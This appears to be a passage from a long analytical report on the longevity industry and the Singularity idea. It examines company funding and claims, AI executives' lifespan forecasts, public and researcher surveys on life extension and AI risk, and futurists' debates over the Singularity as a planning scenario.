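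Google founded Calico, short for California Life Company, three months later and put Arthur Levinson, the former head of the biotechnology firm Genentech, in charge. In its announcement, Google spoke of health, well-being and the challenge of ageing. *Time* put the news on its cover as "Can Google Solve Death?" The reference to death was the magazine's own, as it had been on its 2011 cover about Kurzweil. Between 2014 and 2021, Calico and the drug company AbbVie committed up to $3.5 billion, in stages, to joint research.

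Larry Page told *Time* that curing cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy. The gain would be small because a person who survives cancer at 80 soon faces heart disease, stroke and dementia. A drug that slowed ageing would postpone all of these. This is the main scientific argument for studying ageing rather than one disease at a time, and it doesn't depend on anyone living to 150.

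*National Geographic* has covered the subject repeatedly, but its expectations have gone up and down. Its May 2013 cover showed an infant with the words "This Baby Will Live to Be 120" and an asterisked note that this was not just hype. *Can aging be cured?* (Smith, 2022) opened by saying that scientists "are great at making mice live longer", and a caption predicted that children born in prosperous countries would live into their 90s, some 30 years less than the 2013 cover promised. *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) described a race to rejuvenate the body "approaching the scale of AI". That comparison is badly exaggerated, since xAI's January 2026 funding round alone was more than six times as large as the launch funding of the biggest company in the ageing business.

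### Altos, NewLimit and Retro

Altos Labs opened in January 2022 with $3 billion, part of it reportedly from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. It mainly researches cellular reprogramming. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka found that four proteins could turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Fully resetting cells in a living body is dangerous, because a liver cell that loses its specialised identity stops doing its job and may form a tumour. Researchers therefore try partial reprogramming, exposing cells to only some of the proteins or for only a short time, in the hope of restoring youthful function while the cells keep their identity.

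Yamanaka joined Altos as a scientific leader, and Fierce Biotech's *Altos bursts out of stealth with $3B* listed three other Nobel laureates on the board: Jennifer Doudna, Frances Arnold and David Baltimore. De Grey had never attracted so many scientists of that standing. Their presence is good evidence that cellular rejuvenation had become a respectable research subject, but we can infer little from it about lifespan, which the company left out of its mission. The launch release, reprinted in *Altos Labs’ $3 Billion Launch to Reverse Cellular Aging*, gave the aim as restoring cell health "to reverse disease, injury, and the disabilities that can occur throughout life". The mission statement on Altos Labs' *About* page was nearly the same in 2026.

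NewLimit, founded in 2021 by Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and two partners, is more open about ageing. Its founders say they wanted drugs that would "add healthy years to each of our lives" by treating ageing itself. In June 2026 it raised $435 million in a round led by Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, and joined by the investment arm of the drug maker Eli Lilly. Pharmaphorum's *NewLimit raises $435m for liver trials, and other financings* lists earlier rounds of $110 million, $40 million and $130 million, which bring the total to $715 million. The latest round valued the company at $3.1 billion, more than three times its value a year before, according to Quartz (2026). It plans its first human trial, of a treatment for the liver, in 2027.

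Altman provided the first $180 million for Retro Biosciences, which wants to add ten years to healthy human lifespan. In January, Fortune (2025) reported that Retro was raising $1 billion for trials of three drugs, including a possible treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Sixteen months later, Retro Biosciences' *Next Phase* (2026) announced only an "initial close" of its next financing round. The announcement valued the company at $1.8 billion before the new money but did not give the amount raised. By then Retro had one drug in an early human trial. The drug is a pill meant to restart autophagy, in which cells break down and recycle their own waste.

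The largest promise came from the Saudi government, which created the Hevolution Foundation by royal decree. In 2022 the foundation's leaders spoke of spending up to $1 billion a year on the science of ageing. By early 2025 it reported having committed a little over $400 million in total, which is much less than the publicized figure but still a lot for a field in which academic groups compete for small grants.

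### From "immortality" to "healthspan"

Hevolution says its goal is to lengthen healthspan, the years a person lives in good health. Most of the industry and its lobbyists now use the same language. The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives' *Let's Live Better For Longer* advertised a Washington event on why the United States needs a "healthspan" approach to healthcare. The Buck Institute, an ageing research centre in California, says its mission is to end "the threat of age-related disease".

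One reading is that the aims really have narrowed. Ten extra healthy years would take a typical person in a rich country from about 80 to about 90, which is not radical life extension. Retro's chief executive, Joe Betts-LaCroix, told Inc. that there was no good in taking someone "who's already miserable and keeping them miserable for longer". A company that aims to add ten healthy years can succeed without anyone breaking the record for old age.

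The other reading is that the founders have the same goals as before and have learned to describe them more acceptably. David Sinclair, a Harvard geneticist, supplied some of the best evidence for this in 2026. Life Biosciences, a company he co-founded, had begun the first human trial of partial reprogramming, in patients with glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. National Geographic reported that treating glaucoma was not his primary goal. He chose the eye partly because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "loves enclosed spaces for safety reasons", and he hoped the treatment would be a first step towards reversing ageing altogether. NewLimit's website used the slogan "Diseases, then longevity".

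Companies would use much of this language whatever their founders wanted, because of how drugs are regulated. The FDA approves drugs for diseases and does not treat ageing as one, so a company must name a disease to get a drug to market. In September 2022, witnesses told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the country needed a more modern approval route for longevity treatments, BioWorld reported. Another reason for the language is that large gains in lifespan are hard to measure. A trial can show within a few years whether patients walk faster or have fewer heart attacks, but a trial of whether they live to 120 would take too long for the researchers to finish.

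De Grey has long disliked the word "immortality" and calls longevity a side effect of health. A drug that delayed every major disease of old age would almost certainly lengthen life too, so the words "healthspan" and "lifespan" don't separate modest aims from radical ones very well. The size of the promised gain is a better guide. Retro's stated aim is modest by that measure, while Altos gives no number. NewLimit sets no upper limit and says that medicines for ageing could "benefit humanity for centuries to come". Retro does seem to have narrower ambitions, while NewLimit and Life Biosciences seem mostly to be starting with narrow goals before pursuing broader ones.

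Some campaigners oppose death itself. Adam Gries and Nathan Cheng founded a movement called Vitalism on the principle that death is bad and life is good. They did so partly because sellers of unproven supplements had discredited the word "longevity". Bryan Johnson, who made his fortune in online payments, turned his own diet, sleep and blood tests into a public campaign called "Don't Die". He said in October 2026 that humans were "transitioning to don't die" as a species, and he wants people to accept that they may never experience death. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) asked in *Bryan Johnson's Rx for immortality* whether his measurements slow ageing or amount to "biohacking with a fancy dashboard". Results from one man, with no comparison group, can't settle that, even if every reading improves. Johnson has still made the radical version of life extension famous, and he sells products to his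 followers under his Blueprint brand.

### Presidents, officials and agencies

On 3 September 2025, an open microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both 72, talking about long life as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. Putin's interpreter said people could keep replacing their organs, grow younger and perhaps achieve immortality. Xi replied that some people predicted humans might live to 150 this century. Putin later confirmed to reporters that they had discussed the subject.

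The exchange made news around the world, but Xi was repeating other people's prediction, and neither man announced a policy. Organ transplants would leave the brain as old as before. Still, the conversation shows that the idea had become mainstream enough for two heads of state to make small talk about it.

In the United States, the subject has reached government appointments and budgets. Jim O'Neill, an associate of Thiel and former chief executive of de Grey's SENS Research Foundation, became deputy secretary of health and human services on 9 June 2025 (HHS, *Jim O’Neill Sworn in as Deputy Secretary of Health and Human Services*, 2025). The appointment came twenty years after the gerontologists' attack and made him second in command of the department that contains the FDA and the National Institutes of Health. Gries called this "the most pro-longevity administration in American history"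 in an article reposted by Infotechzy (2026). According to the same article, Mehmet Oz, the head of the Medicare and Medicaid agency, had also spoken about longevity.

O'Neill did not keep the job for long. The administration removed him in February 2026 as part of a wider restructuring and nominated him to lead the National Science Foundation instead, according to the University of Washington's *Jim O'Neill nominated as NSF director* (2026). His removal left the movement without its most senior ally in the health department. On 18 November a Senate committee cancelled its vote on his nomination. *Senate Committee Cancels Vote on NSF Director* (Knott, 2026) reports that the committee's Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, would not support him. Cassidy said that O'Neill had not stood up enough for science as acting head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that his role in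 the earlier firing of its director, Susan Monarez, raised further concerns. These stated reasons did not concern longevity, so the cancellation does not show opposition to life extension.

Research funding has held up better. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), created in 2022, is putting $144 million into studies of ageing, according to a *Science* article reposted by the Barshop Institute (2026). One team plans a home kit that people could use to measure their ageing scores. Another, which includes the geneticist Nir Barzilai, will search data and tissue from trials of four existing drugs, including the diabetes drug metformin, for biomarkers, which are biological measurements that might signal slower ageing. A reliable biomarker would let researchers test a drug in a few years, without waiting to see how long participants live.

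Steven Austad, a biologist of ageing, told *Science* that ARPA-H "did the right thing by focusing on health" because health is easier to measure than longevity. He favours this cautious approach even though he has a long-standing bet that somebody born before 2001 will live to 150.

In 2025 Montana also passed a law that lets licensed clinics sell drugs that have completed only phase 1 trials, the small early trials that mainly test safety. Longevity campaigners had lobbied for it. The law is institutional adoption in the strict sense, but it gives access to treatments without evidence that they lengthen life. It could even slow research, since patients who can buy a drug have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

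### The lifespans that AI executives promise

The heads of AI companies reconnected the two ideas when they began to talk about biology. Amodei made the most detailed case in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, and thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. The results he listed included a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He wrote that people might then reach escape velocity, though he did not guarantee that biology allows it.

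Amodei gave two main reasons for the figure of 150. The first is that some drugs already lengthen the lives of rats by 25 to 50%. The second is that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, so another doubling in a "compressed" twenty-first century would be on trend. The second reason is weak, because medicine can't repeat the large gain that came from saving children. It also assumes a trend of repeated doubling. At the historical pace of three months a year, a hundred years of progress would add 25 years, raising life expectancy from 75 to about 100.

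His argument about speed is better. He thought the most important missing tool might be reliable biomarkers of ageing, because they would allow quick experiments, and the ARPA-H teams are looking for such biomarkers. But AI can't complete a ten-year safety study in one year. His essay also addresses only one of the probabilities a forecast needs, the chance of much longer lives if powerful AI arrives.

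Hassabis told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end all disease, perhaps within a decade. Altman has put his own money and his company's technology into research on ageing. OpenAI built a specialised model with Retro to redesign Yamanaka's proteins, and in August 2025 the two companies reported that, in laboratory dishes, the new versions switched on stem cell markers far more strongly than the originals. This is a real use of AI in ageing research, but it is still far from extending anyone's life. By contrast, Musk said in 2022 that very long lives would suffocate society, because most people die without changing their minds.

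So a company that develops drugs for ageing promises ten extra years, while the head of an AI company talks of seventy or more. One explanation is that AI executives better understand how fast research is about to become. Another is that biotechnology companies have to defend their claims to the FDA and their results to investors, whereas Anthropic will never have to produce trial data on living to 150. The second explanation doesn't require anyone to have special foresight, and it fits the fact that Sinclair and Armstrong also sound more radical about the distant future than about their first trials.

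### What the investment measures

It is often unclear what investors in these companies hope for. Eli Lilly can profit from NewLimit if the liver treatment works for liver disease, even if it never extends maximum lifespan. The amount invested also depends on how much capital is available, not just on the biology. Armstrong helped found NewLimit in 2021, the year his cryptocurrency company, Coinbase, went public, and Altos raised its $3 billion near the end of a long boom in technology shares.

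NewLimit's investors tripled the company's value before it had treated a patient in a trial. They may still have been responding to evidence. NewLimit attributed its faster timetable to a prototype that reverses the age of old human liver cells, and that result may well have impressed them.

Money can also improve the odds by paying for more attempts, as the calculation about SENS requires, but it cannot make a mistaken theory of ageing correct. Unity Biotechnology tried to treat diseases of ageing by killing worn-out cells that do not die on their own, one of de Grey's seven kinds of damage. Its backers included Bezos and Thiel, and it went public in 2018. Its lead drug failed in patients with arthritic knees in 2020, and the company shut down in 2025.

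## What counts and opinion surveys show about acceptance

Opinion surveys and counts of how often people write about or search for the Singularity and living to 150 help show what the wider public thinks of these ideas. Funding for ageing research and keynote speeches about the Singularity don't show this.

### Counting words

Google's Ngram Viewer charts how often a phrase appears each year in the books Google has scanned. It plots only phrases that occur in at least 40 books, according to the reference article *Google Ngram Viewer*. Its collection ends in 2019, so it misses the years in which Altman and Musk revived the word "singularity".

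A bigger problem is that "singularity" has several other meanings. Mathematicians use the word often, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Engineers use it for a position in which a robot arm can no longer move in some direction, so adding "robot" to a search doesn't remove the unwanted results. Searching for "technological singularity" returns far fewer of them but misses anyone who just writes "the Singularity", as Musk did in January 2026. "Life extension" and "longevity" have the same problem, because engineers extend the lives of nuclear reactors and warheads, and biologists write about the longevity of seeds.

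*Bridging expectations and science* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search for "anti-ageing" or "longevity" in Web of Science, a database of academic papers, found 32,843 publications from 1991 to 2015 and 35,399 from 2016 to 2024. The annual average tripled, from about 1,300 to about 3,900. This overstates the growth of interest in longer human lives, because scientists published more about almost everything in the later period and some of these papers must concern skin creams or long-lived trees.

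Search figures are less reliable still. Exploding Topics' *Ai singularity*, a page from a commercial trend tracker, puts the search volume for "AI singularity" at 8,100, up 1,700%. An earlier copy of the page puts it at 9,900, up 5,100%. These figures imply starting volumes of about 450 and 190, respectively, which are so small that almost any news story would produce a large percentage increase.

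The best long-term count of press coverage is for AI as a whole. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) extracted some 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from more than three million *New York Times* articles published from 1986 to 2016. Three paid online workers labelled each paragraph for its mood and for particular hopes and fears. The labels included a Singularity that benefits humanity, with immortality as the example, and a Singularity that harms it.

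The share of articles mentioning AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI grew to more than three times its 1980s level, and hopeful mentions of people merging with machines also became more common. Fast and Horvitz did not include the Singularity among the clear trends they identified. Their method would have missed some coverage of it anyway, because the workers who labeled articles never saw one about Kurzweil unless it used one of the three search terms. The labels are also rough, since one worker's vote was enough to apply a label. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

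The rise in 2009 coincides with the first Singularity Summit in New York and with the *h+* interviewer's remark that the subject had become mainstream. Fast and Horvitz thought the cause was unclear, but pointed to progress in neural networks and to a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. The researchers in the story helped bring attention to AI, but the interim report of their panel, which Horvitz had co-chaired, recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and a "coming singularity".

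### Two Pew surveys, twelve years apart

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, surveyed 2,012 American adults by telephone in March and April 2013 for *Living to 120 and Beyond*. Pew meant the survey partly as a baseline. It had begun polling on same-sex marriage in 1996, seven years before Massachusetts became the first state to allow it, and wanted an equally early measure of opinion on other emerging issues.

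Most respondents to Pew's survey (54%) had heard nothing about radical life extension, while 38% had heard a little and 7% a lot. Pew then described medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. When asked whether they would want the treatments, 56% said no and 38% said yes, although 68% thought most other people would want them. About half expected the treatments to be bad for society. A quarter thought the average American would live to 120 by 2050, whereas 69% expected a cure for most cancers by then.

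Respondents to the Pew Research Center survey had mostly practical worries. Two thirds expected each of three problems: longer lives would strain natural resources, only the wealthy would get the treatments, and scientists would offer the treatments before understanding their health effects. Fewer, 58%, called the treatments "fundamentally unnatural". Belief in God and attendance at religious services made little difference to people's views.

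Pew also asked how long people would ideally like to live. The median answer was 90, and only 9% named an age above 100. Yet 38% wanted a treatment that would take them to 120, so nearly three in ten must have accepted the treatment without naming an ideal age above 100. Many people probably said yes to a medicine that slows ageing and paid less attention to the age of 120.

In September 2025 Pew surveyed 8,750 adults, mostly online, and asked, "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?" The median was again 90. About 11% gave an age above 100, with 6% choosing 101 to 120 and 5% choosing 121 or older. The rise from 9% in 2013 is barely larger than sampling error, and the switch from telephone interviews could account for it, since people may be more willing to type an unusual age than to say it to a stranger. The survey's topic also changed, from life extension and medical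 advances in 2013 to growing older in 2025, with questions on retirement savings and memory loss.

The online form accepted no age above 200, with instructions to enter 200 for anything higher. The mean of 91 therefore understates the wishes of people who wanted to live past 200, but the cap can't affect the median. Respondents also strongly favored round numbers. In *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91*, Pew Research Center reported that 29% wanted to reach at least 100, and about 18% must have named exactly 100.

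The most useful result is that the median desired lifespan did not change. The typical American still wanted to live about a dozen years longer than the average lifespan, even though Google's Calico had begun work, Altos had raised $3 billion and Bryan Johnson had become famous between the two surveys. The published 2025 answers don't repeat the treatment question, so the share who would refuse may now be lower than the earlier 56%. People are certainly willing to buy anti-ageing products, since 21% had taken supplements such as collagen to look younger in 2025, about twice the share who wanted to live past 100.

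### How the wording moves the answer

People may refuse extra decades because they imagine spending them in a nursing home. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, using an online sample of 1,000. They asked people whether they would want to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely if they were guaranteed to stay youthful in both mind and body, in mind only, or in body only. When only one was guaranteed, 65.3% of answers were for 85. When both were guaranteed, 79.7% of people chose 120 or longer, including the 42% of the sample who chose to live indefinitely.

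Later papers have overstated this result. Yu and colleagues reported "120 or longer" as lifespans exceeding 120 years, although anyone who chose 120 asked for no more than 120. They also reported that 53.1% wanted to live indefinitely, but that figure is a share of the 797 people who chose 120 or longer, not of all 1,000.

The health guarantee explains only part of the difference from Pew. When Donner and colleagues repeated the test on 1,500 people through Google Surveys, the guarantee raised the share who wanted 120 years or more by 17 percentage points, from 57.4% to 74.4%. But even 57.4% is more than six times the share who told Pew they wanted to live past 100. One reason may be that the main survey offered no answer between 85 and 120, so someone who wanted to reach 100 had to choose either an ordinary lifespan or a near-record one. Pew let people name any age, and most chose one close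 to what they had seen in their own families or a little above it.

YouGov asked a looser question in a November 2018 poll of about 1,200 Americans, which Milova described in *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension*, an article on the advocacy site Lifespan.io. In the poll, 19% wanted to live forever, 42% wanted to live longer than a normal lifespan but not forever, and 23% wanted no more than a normal lifespan. Milova added the first two figures and wrote that over 60% wanted radical life extension. But the 42% may include people who only hope to reach 90, since that is already more than a normal lifespan. YouGov also asked the question in a survey about burials, which can't have been a neutral setting.

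A survey in Singapore gives the strongest reason to doubt that a guarantee of good health would be enough to make people want radically longer lives. *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* (Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 2,003 adults interviewed at home in 2024. Even when asked to assume optimal physical and mental health forever, about 65% chose a lifespan between 60 and 90 years, and only about 8% wanted more than 120.

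Rosenthal and colleagues suggested that culture might explain the contrast with Donner's Americans, and earlier studies have also found shorter desired lifespans in East Asia. But the two surveys also offered different answers. The Singapore survey included bands from 60 to 90 and from 90 to 120, so its respondents did not face a gap between 85 and 120, as Donner's did. A fair test of the cultural explanation would offer the same answers in both countries.

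The Singapore team also asked about taking existing drugs, such as the diabetes medicine metformin, to "optimize health". About a third were willing, after reading a short text that described the drugs as safe for most people. Willingness had almost no connection with how long respondents wanted to live, and depended most on whether they thought the drugs would work. This suggests that demand for an ageing drug is poor evidence that people want very long lives, because a person may take metformin to avoid a stroke at 75 and have no interest in reaching 120.

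*Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 249 adults in Switzerland about cryonics, the freezing of people after legal death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Of these adults, 25.7% said they would live indefinitely if they could, and 23.7% wanted another 100 youthful years. The researchers work for organisations that promote or provide cryonics, and their questionnaire began with an encouraging description of it. With a sample this small, the 25.7% figure could easily be off by five points either way.

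Their article also shows that stated interest may be a poor guide to what people do. It cites a US survey in which 6% of respondents said they had decided on cryonics. That share would be about 15 million American adults, but only about 3,100 people in the United States have made the arrangements.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of researchers have measured belief in Good's idea of an intelligence explosion more directly than surveys of the public have. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and about a fifth replied. Respondents judged the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 12% thought it quite likely that the argument was broadly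 correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely.

Half of the researchers therefore gave the argument at least even odds. But researchers can accept that a loop could have this effect without expecting it to happen. In the same survey, the median researcher thought that within two years of machines being able to outdo people at every task, there was a 20% chance of an explosion in global technological progress and a 10% chance of machines becoming vastly better than people at everything. AI Impacts asked about the argument again in 2023 with a much larger sample and got a broadly similar spread of answers.

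Forecasting panels in 2025 considered more specific events. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked a small group for the chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, a much smaller speedup than the tenfold one in the 2016 question. The median AI expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, said 8%. A larger expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a little under a 25% chance to its fastest scenario for 2030, in which AI could do years of research in days.

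These answers came before the declarations of 2026. In July of that year, Altman said that we were in the singularity. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reported that the university's experts disagreed, because AI could not yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. A few academics from one university can't represent expert opinion in general. They were also objecting to the claim that the singularity had already happened, and someone could reject that claim and still think an intelligence explosion likely within ten years.

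### What the public thinks about powerful AI

Pollsters seldom use the word "Singularity", but Morning Consult did when it surveyed 2,203 US adults in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Its article, *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity*, defined singularity as the point at which artificial general intelligence (AGI) exceeds human intelligence. Two in five respondents said they were aware of the concept of AI singularity, and three in five had seen, read or heard at least something about AGI. Roughly three in five were concerned that AGI could exceed human intelligence.

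Surveys can easily overstate awareness, since some respondents say they have heard of almost anything. In the same survey, seven in ten thought current AI tools could achieve AGI, although two in three had never used one. Many were presumably answering from films and headlines. The survey is good evidence that the word was known well beyond its subculture, but it does not show that 40% of Americans could have explained it.

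By 2026 far more people had tried the technology. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that 46% of US adults used AI tools at least weekly, while 44% had used them minimally or not at all. Even so, most Americans did not think the Singularity had arrived, if the term means that AI has surpassed human intelligence. YouGov (2026) polled 1,110 adult citizens in mid-July, days before Altman's remark, and found that 33% thought AI was better than people at questions that need complex reasoning, while 28% thought it was worse. For creativity, the figures were 25% and 37%.

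Many people surveyed did think AI was dangerous. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in September 2026, 73% were very or somewhat concerned, and the share who were very concerned was 38%, double YouGov's 19%. Part of this rise comes from the wording, because Quinnipiac asked whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to agree with than the claim that AI would end the human race. Quinnipiac's poll also followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. A *Politico* poll that month, which Anadolu Agency's *Anket* reported in Turkish, asked people to rate the risk rather than their concern. In that poll, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% called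 the risk seriously high, and a third called it moderate.

Quinnipiac asked these people which worried them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Only the second answer resembles the loss of control that Vinge and Good had in mind, so the survey doesn't show that most of them accept the idea of an intelligence explosion.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until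 somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted the companies to slow down.

These answers don't show that people want the event Altman called "hugely positive", or that they think rapid progress is an illusion. People who complain that AI is moving too fast presumably believe that it is advancing, and in March, Quinnipiac University (2026) had found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

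### Whether attention brought acceptance

Attention to life extension grew a great deal, but acceptance hardly moved, at least by the one measure that Pew has repeated. Pew's 2013 figures suggest that hearing about radical life extension does little to raise approval. Among people who had heard of it, 46% thought it would be good for society, compared with 38% of those who had heard nothing. Even if hearing about it caused the whole difference, raising awareness from 45% of the public to, say, 70% would lift approval only from 41% to about 44%. Some of the difference surely exists because people who like the idea are more likely to read about it.

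The idea of machines that surpass people became familiar, but concern about it probably grew, even allowing for changes in survey wording, and approval of AI fell in the year when company heads were announcing the Singularity. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most sharply among young adults. Worries about jobs and distrust of the companies may have had more to do with this than any theory about the future. But in Morning Consult's earlier poll, people who knew of AGI or AI singularity were already more cautious, with nearly two thirds supporting a pause in developing advanced AI, compared with slightly over half of the general public. People who had heard of life extension, by contrast, liked it somewhat better than those who had not.

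## What futurists argue about the Singularity as a planning idea

Planners need to know whether thinking about the Singularity improves their plans. Polls measure only how many people believe in it or fear it. Futurists, philosophers and science fiction writers were arguing about its value for planning years before the heads of AI companies began to announce its arrival.

### The case for planning around a discontinuity

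Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny* introduced an exchange on the Singularity in a 2006 issue of *The Futurist*, the World Future Society's magazine. Kurzweil wrote there that earlier generations expected the future to resemble the past and were nearly always right, because technology changed too slowly for anyone to notice. He thought people still underestimated change because they did not allow for its acceleration.

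Nordmann disputed that progress is speeding up at all. He compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear power. Nordmann was born in 1956 and thought that, apart from computers and the contraceptive pill, he had seen much less. This comparison weakens the case for extrapolating a rising curve. But it supports the more modest argument for considering discontinuities, since a planner in 1890 who assumed continuity would have missed almost everything his grandmother saw arrive.

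The Singularity also gives planners a mechanism to watch, AI improving AI. They can track the share of AI research done by machines and whether progress speeds up as that share rises. If machines did most of the research and the pace of progress stayed the same, the scenario would look much less likely.

In dw2blog's *singularity principles*, the futurist David Wood also writes that solutions will be far easier well before a singularity, because afterwards "leverage is gone". The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that in 2025 published a dire forecast about AI, drew a similar conclusion in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wanted to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research. The plan depends on the group's view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can postpone it until the world is ready.

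However, people who imagine one discontinuity may not imagine the right one. *The Singularity Isn't Simple! (However We Look at It)* (2018) gives the example of Michael Moorcock's *Dancers at the End of Time*, a 1970s trilogy set millions of years from now. Its characters wear rings that give them almost unlimited power, but they have to fly to the other side of the planet to see what is happening there. Moorcock had not thought of anything like the internet, which most people in rich countries would be using about two decades later.

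### When the alternative becomes the default

In *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, Schroeder (2011), a science fiction writer who also works in foresight, argued that the Singularity no longer worked as a scenario. He describes foresight as designing against surprise. His example of planning for a default future is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its German border after the First World War. In 1940 the main German attack came through the Ardennes, north of the strongest defences.

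Schroeder argued that a scenario can grow so elaborate that it becomes a paradigm, a set of mutually supporting beliefs with its own champions and institutions. The Singularity combines beliefs about computing power, intelligence and the causes of social change. People who hold all of these beliefs will judge any rival scenario by them, so Schroeder thought planners needed a rival paradigm as well as rival scenarios.

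He attributed the view that the Singularity had become "the new default future" to many people in the foresight community, but he did not count them. Some of the best evidence for it is a humorous online presentation that a group of self-described grumpy futurists wrote together in the week before his post, and that Raford (2011) published in *Alternatives to the Singularity*. The contributors were evidently tired of hearing about the Singularity. One of their alternatives was the Crapularity, in which 3D printing, spam and automatic billing fill people's spare rooms with rubbish they have to pay for. A contributor from the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a forecasting organisation, joked that everyone on Earth would soon be adding to the document to complain about "THE FUTURE we are being sold".

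But they were a small and unusual group. Most finance ministries and insurers in 2011 surely planned on continuity, so for them the Singularity would have challenged the default. Schroeder's objection therefore depends on the audience, since a Singularity scenario can unsettle actuaries but merely confirm what AI executives already believe.

Schroeder proposed a rival paradigm, the Rewilding, in which intelligence is not the main driver of change and artificial systems become more like natural ones as they grow more efficient. He said it was not his job to determine whether this was true. The Rewilding would be hard to plan with, because he gave few events that would distinguish it from other futures. But it draws attention to an assumption behind Singularity scenarios, that more intelligence always brings faster change. A planner can test that assumption case by case, for instance by asking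 which parts of a ten-year drug trial a cleverer researcher could shorten.

He also cited the futurist Richard Slaughter, who complained in 1998 that science fiction swung between naive optimism and naive apocalypse, which left society with two default futures and no ability to plan for a third. Wood's more recent writing fits this description. In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, he expects technological change to bring "either global destruction or a paradise-like sustainable superabundance". A pension fund can do little with either outcome, because nobody would need a pension.

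Strategic Philosophy's 2009 blog post *Singularity and Surge Scenarios* made the same complaint about polarisation two years before Schroeder. The blogger thought Kurzweil's success had divided people into those who found the Singularity obvious and those who found it silly, so that it "sucks in all discussion of possible futures". The blogger was almost certainly Max More, a philosopher who co-founded the Extropy Institute, an early transhumanist organisation. A biographical note in a book he edited with Vita-More calls him a "strategic philosopher", and the post contrasts the Singularity with a "Surge", a term More had defined in 2002.

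The post offers ten scenarios, which combine five rates of technological change with two ways of bringing them about, central direction or many separate choices. The rates are reversal, standstill, steady progress, Surge and Singularity. In a Surge, technology advances exponentially but with pauses and setbacks. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes More as saying that a surge gradually tails off, whereas the curves of a Singularity become vertical. More returned to the subject in 2025 with the essays "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity", published in *Extropic Thoughts*.

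The 2009 post lists slow adoption, organisational inertia and regulation among the brakes on progress, with American nuclear power as the example. More and Kurzweil had already debated such delays in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). More pointed out that businesses used computers for decades before productivity clearly rose in the mid-1990s. Kurzweil answered that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the underlying trends. Both could be right, because the price of computing can fall smoothly across the world while a hospital takes twenty years to change how it works, and planners usually have to deal with slow institutional change like the hospital's.

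Supporters of the idea have also described alternatives to it. Vinge devoted a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, to three scenarios without one. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) discussed four families of futures: extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau, and a posthuman condition. So the idea doesn't require people to take sides, though many do.

### Inevitability, neglect and the comparison with religion

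In *Singing the Singularity*, Treder (2009) objected to how supporters talked about the Singularity. He was a transhumanist who once ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and he thought some discontinuity driven by intelligence would probably occur before 2100. But he argued that people who call an unprovable event inevitable lose credibility on everything else they recommend. He also argued that expecting a superintelligence to solve poverty, war and climate change soon gives them an excuse to neglect these problems. And he thought it hubristic to promise a "friendly" Singularity when people had not learned to control older technologies.

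Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute, replied on his blog and in the comments under Treder's article. He wrote that most people seriously devoted to the Singularity had a much more nuanced view than Kurzweil's, and mentioned a colleague's talk on arms control and intelligence explosions. Another commenter said Treder had taken his definition from a declaration that Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager and later disowned. The same commenter pointed out that Treder accused the institute's supporters both of assuming that the Singularity would go well and of arrogance for trying to make it go well, although people who were sure of a good outcome would have no need to try.

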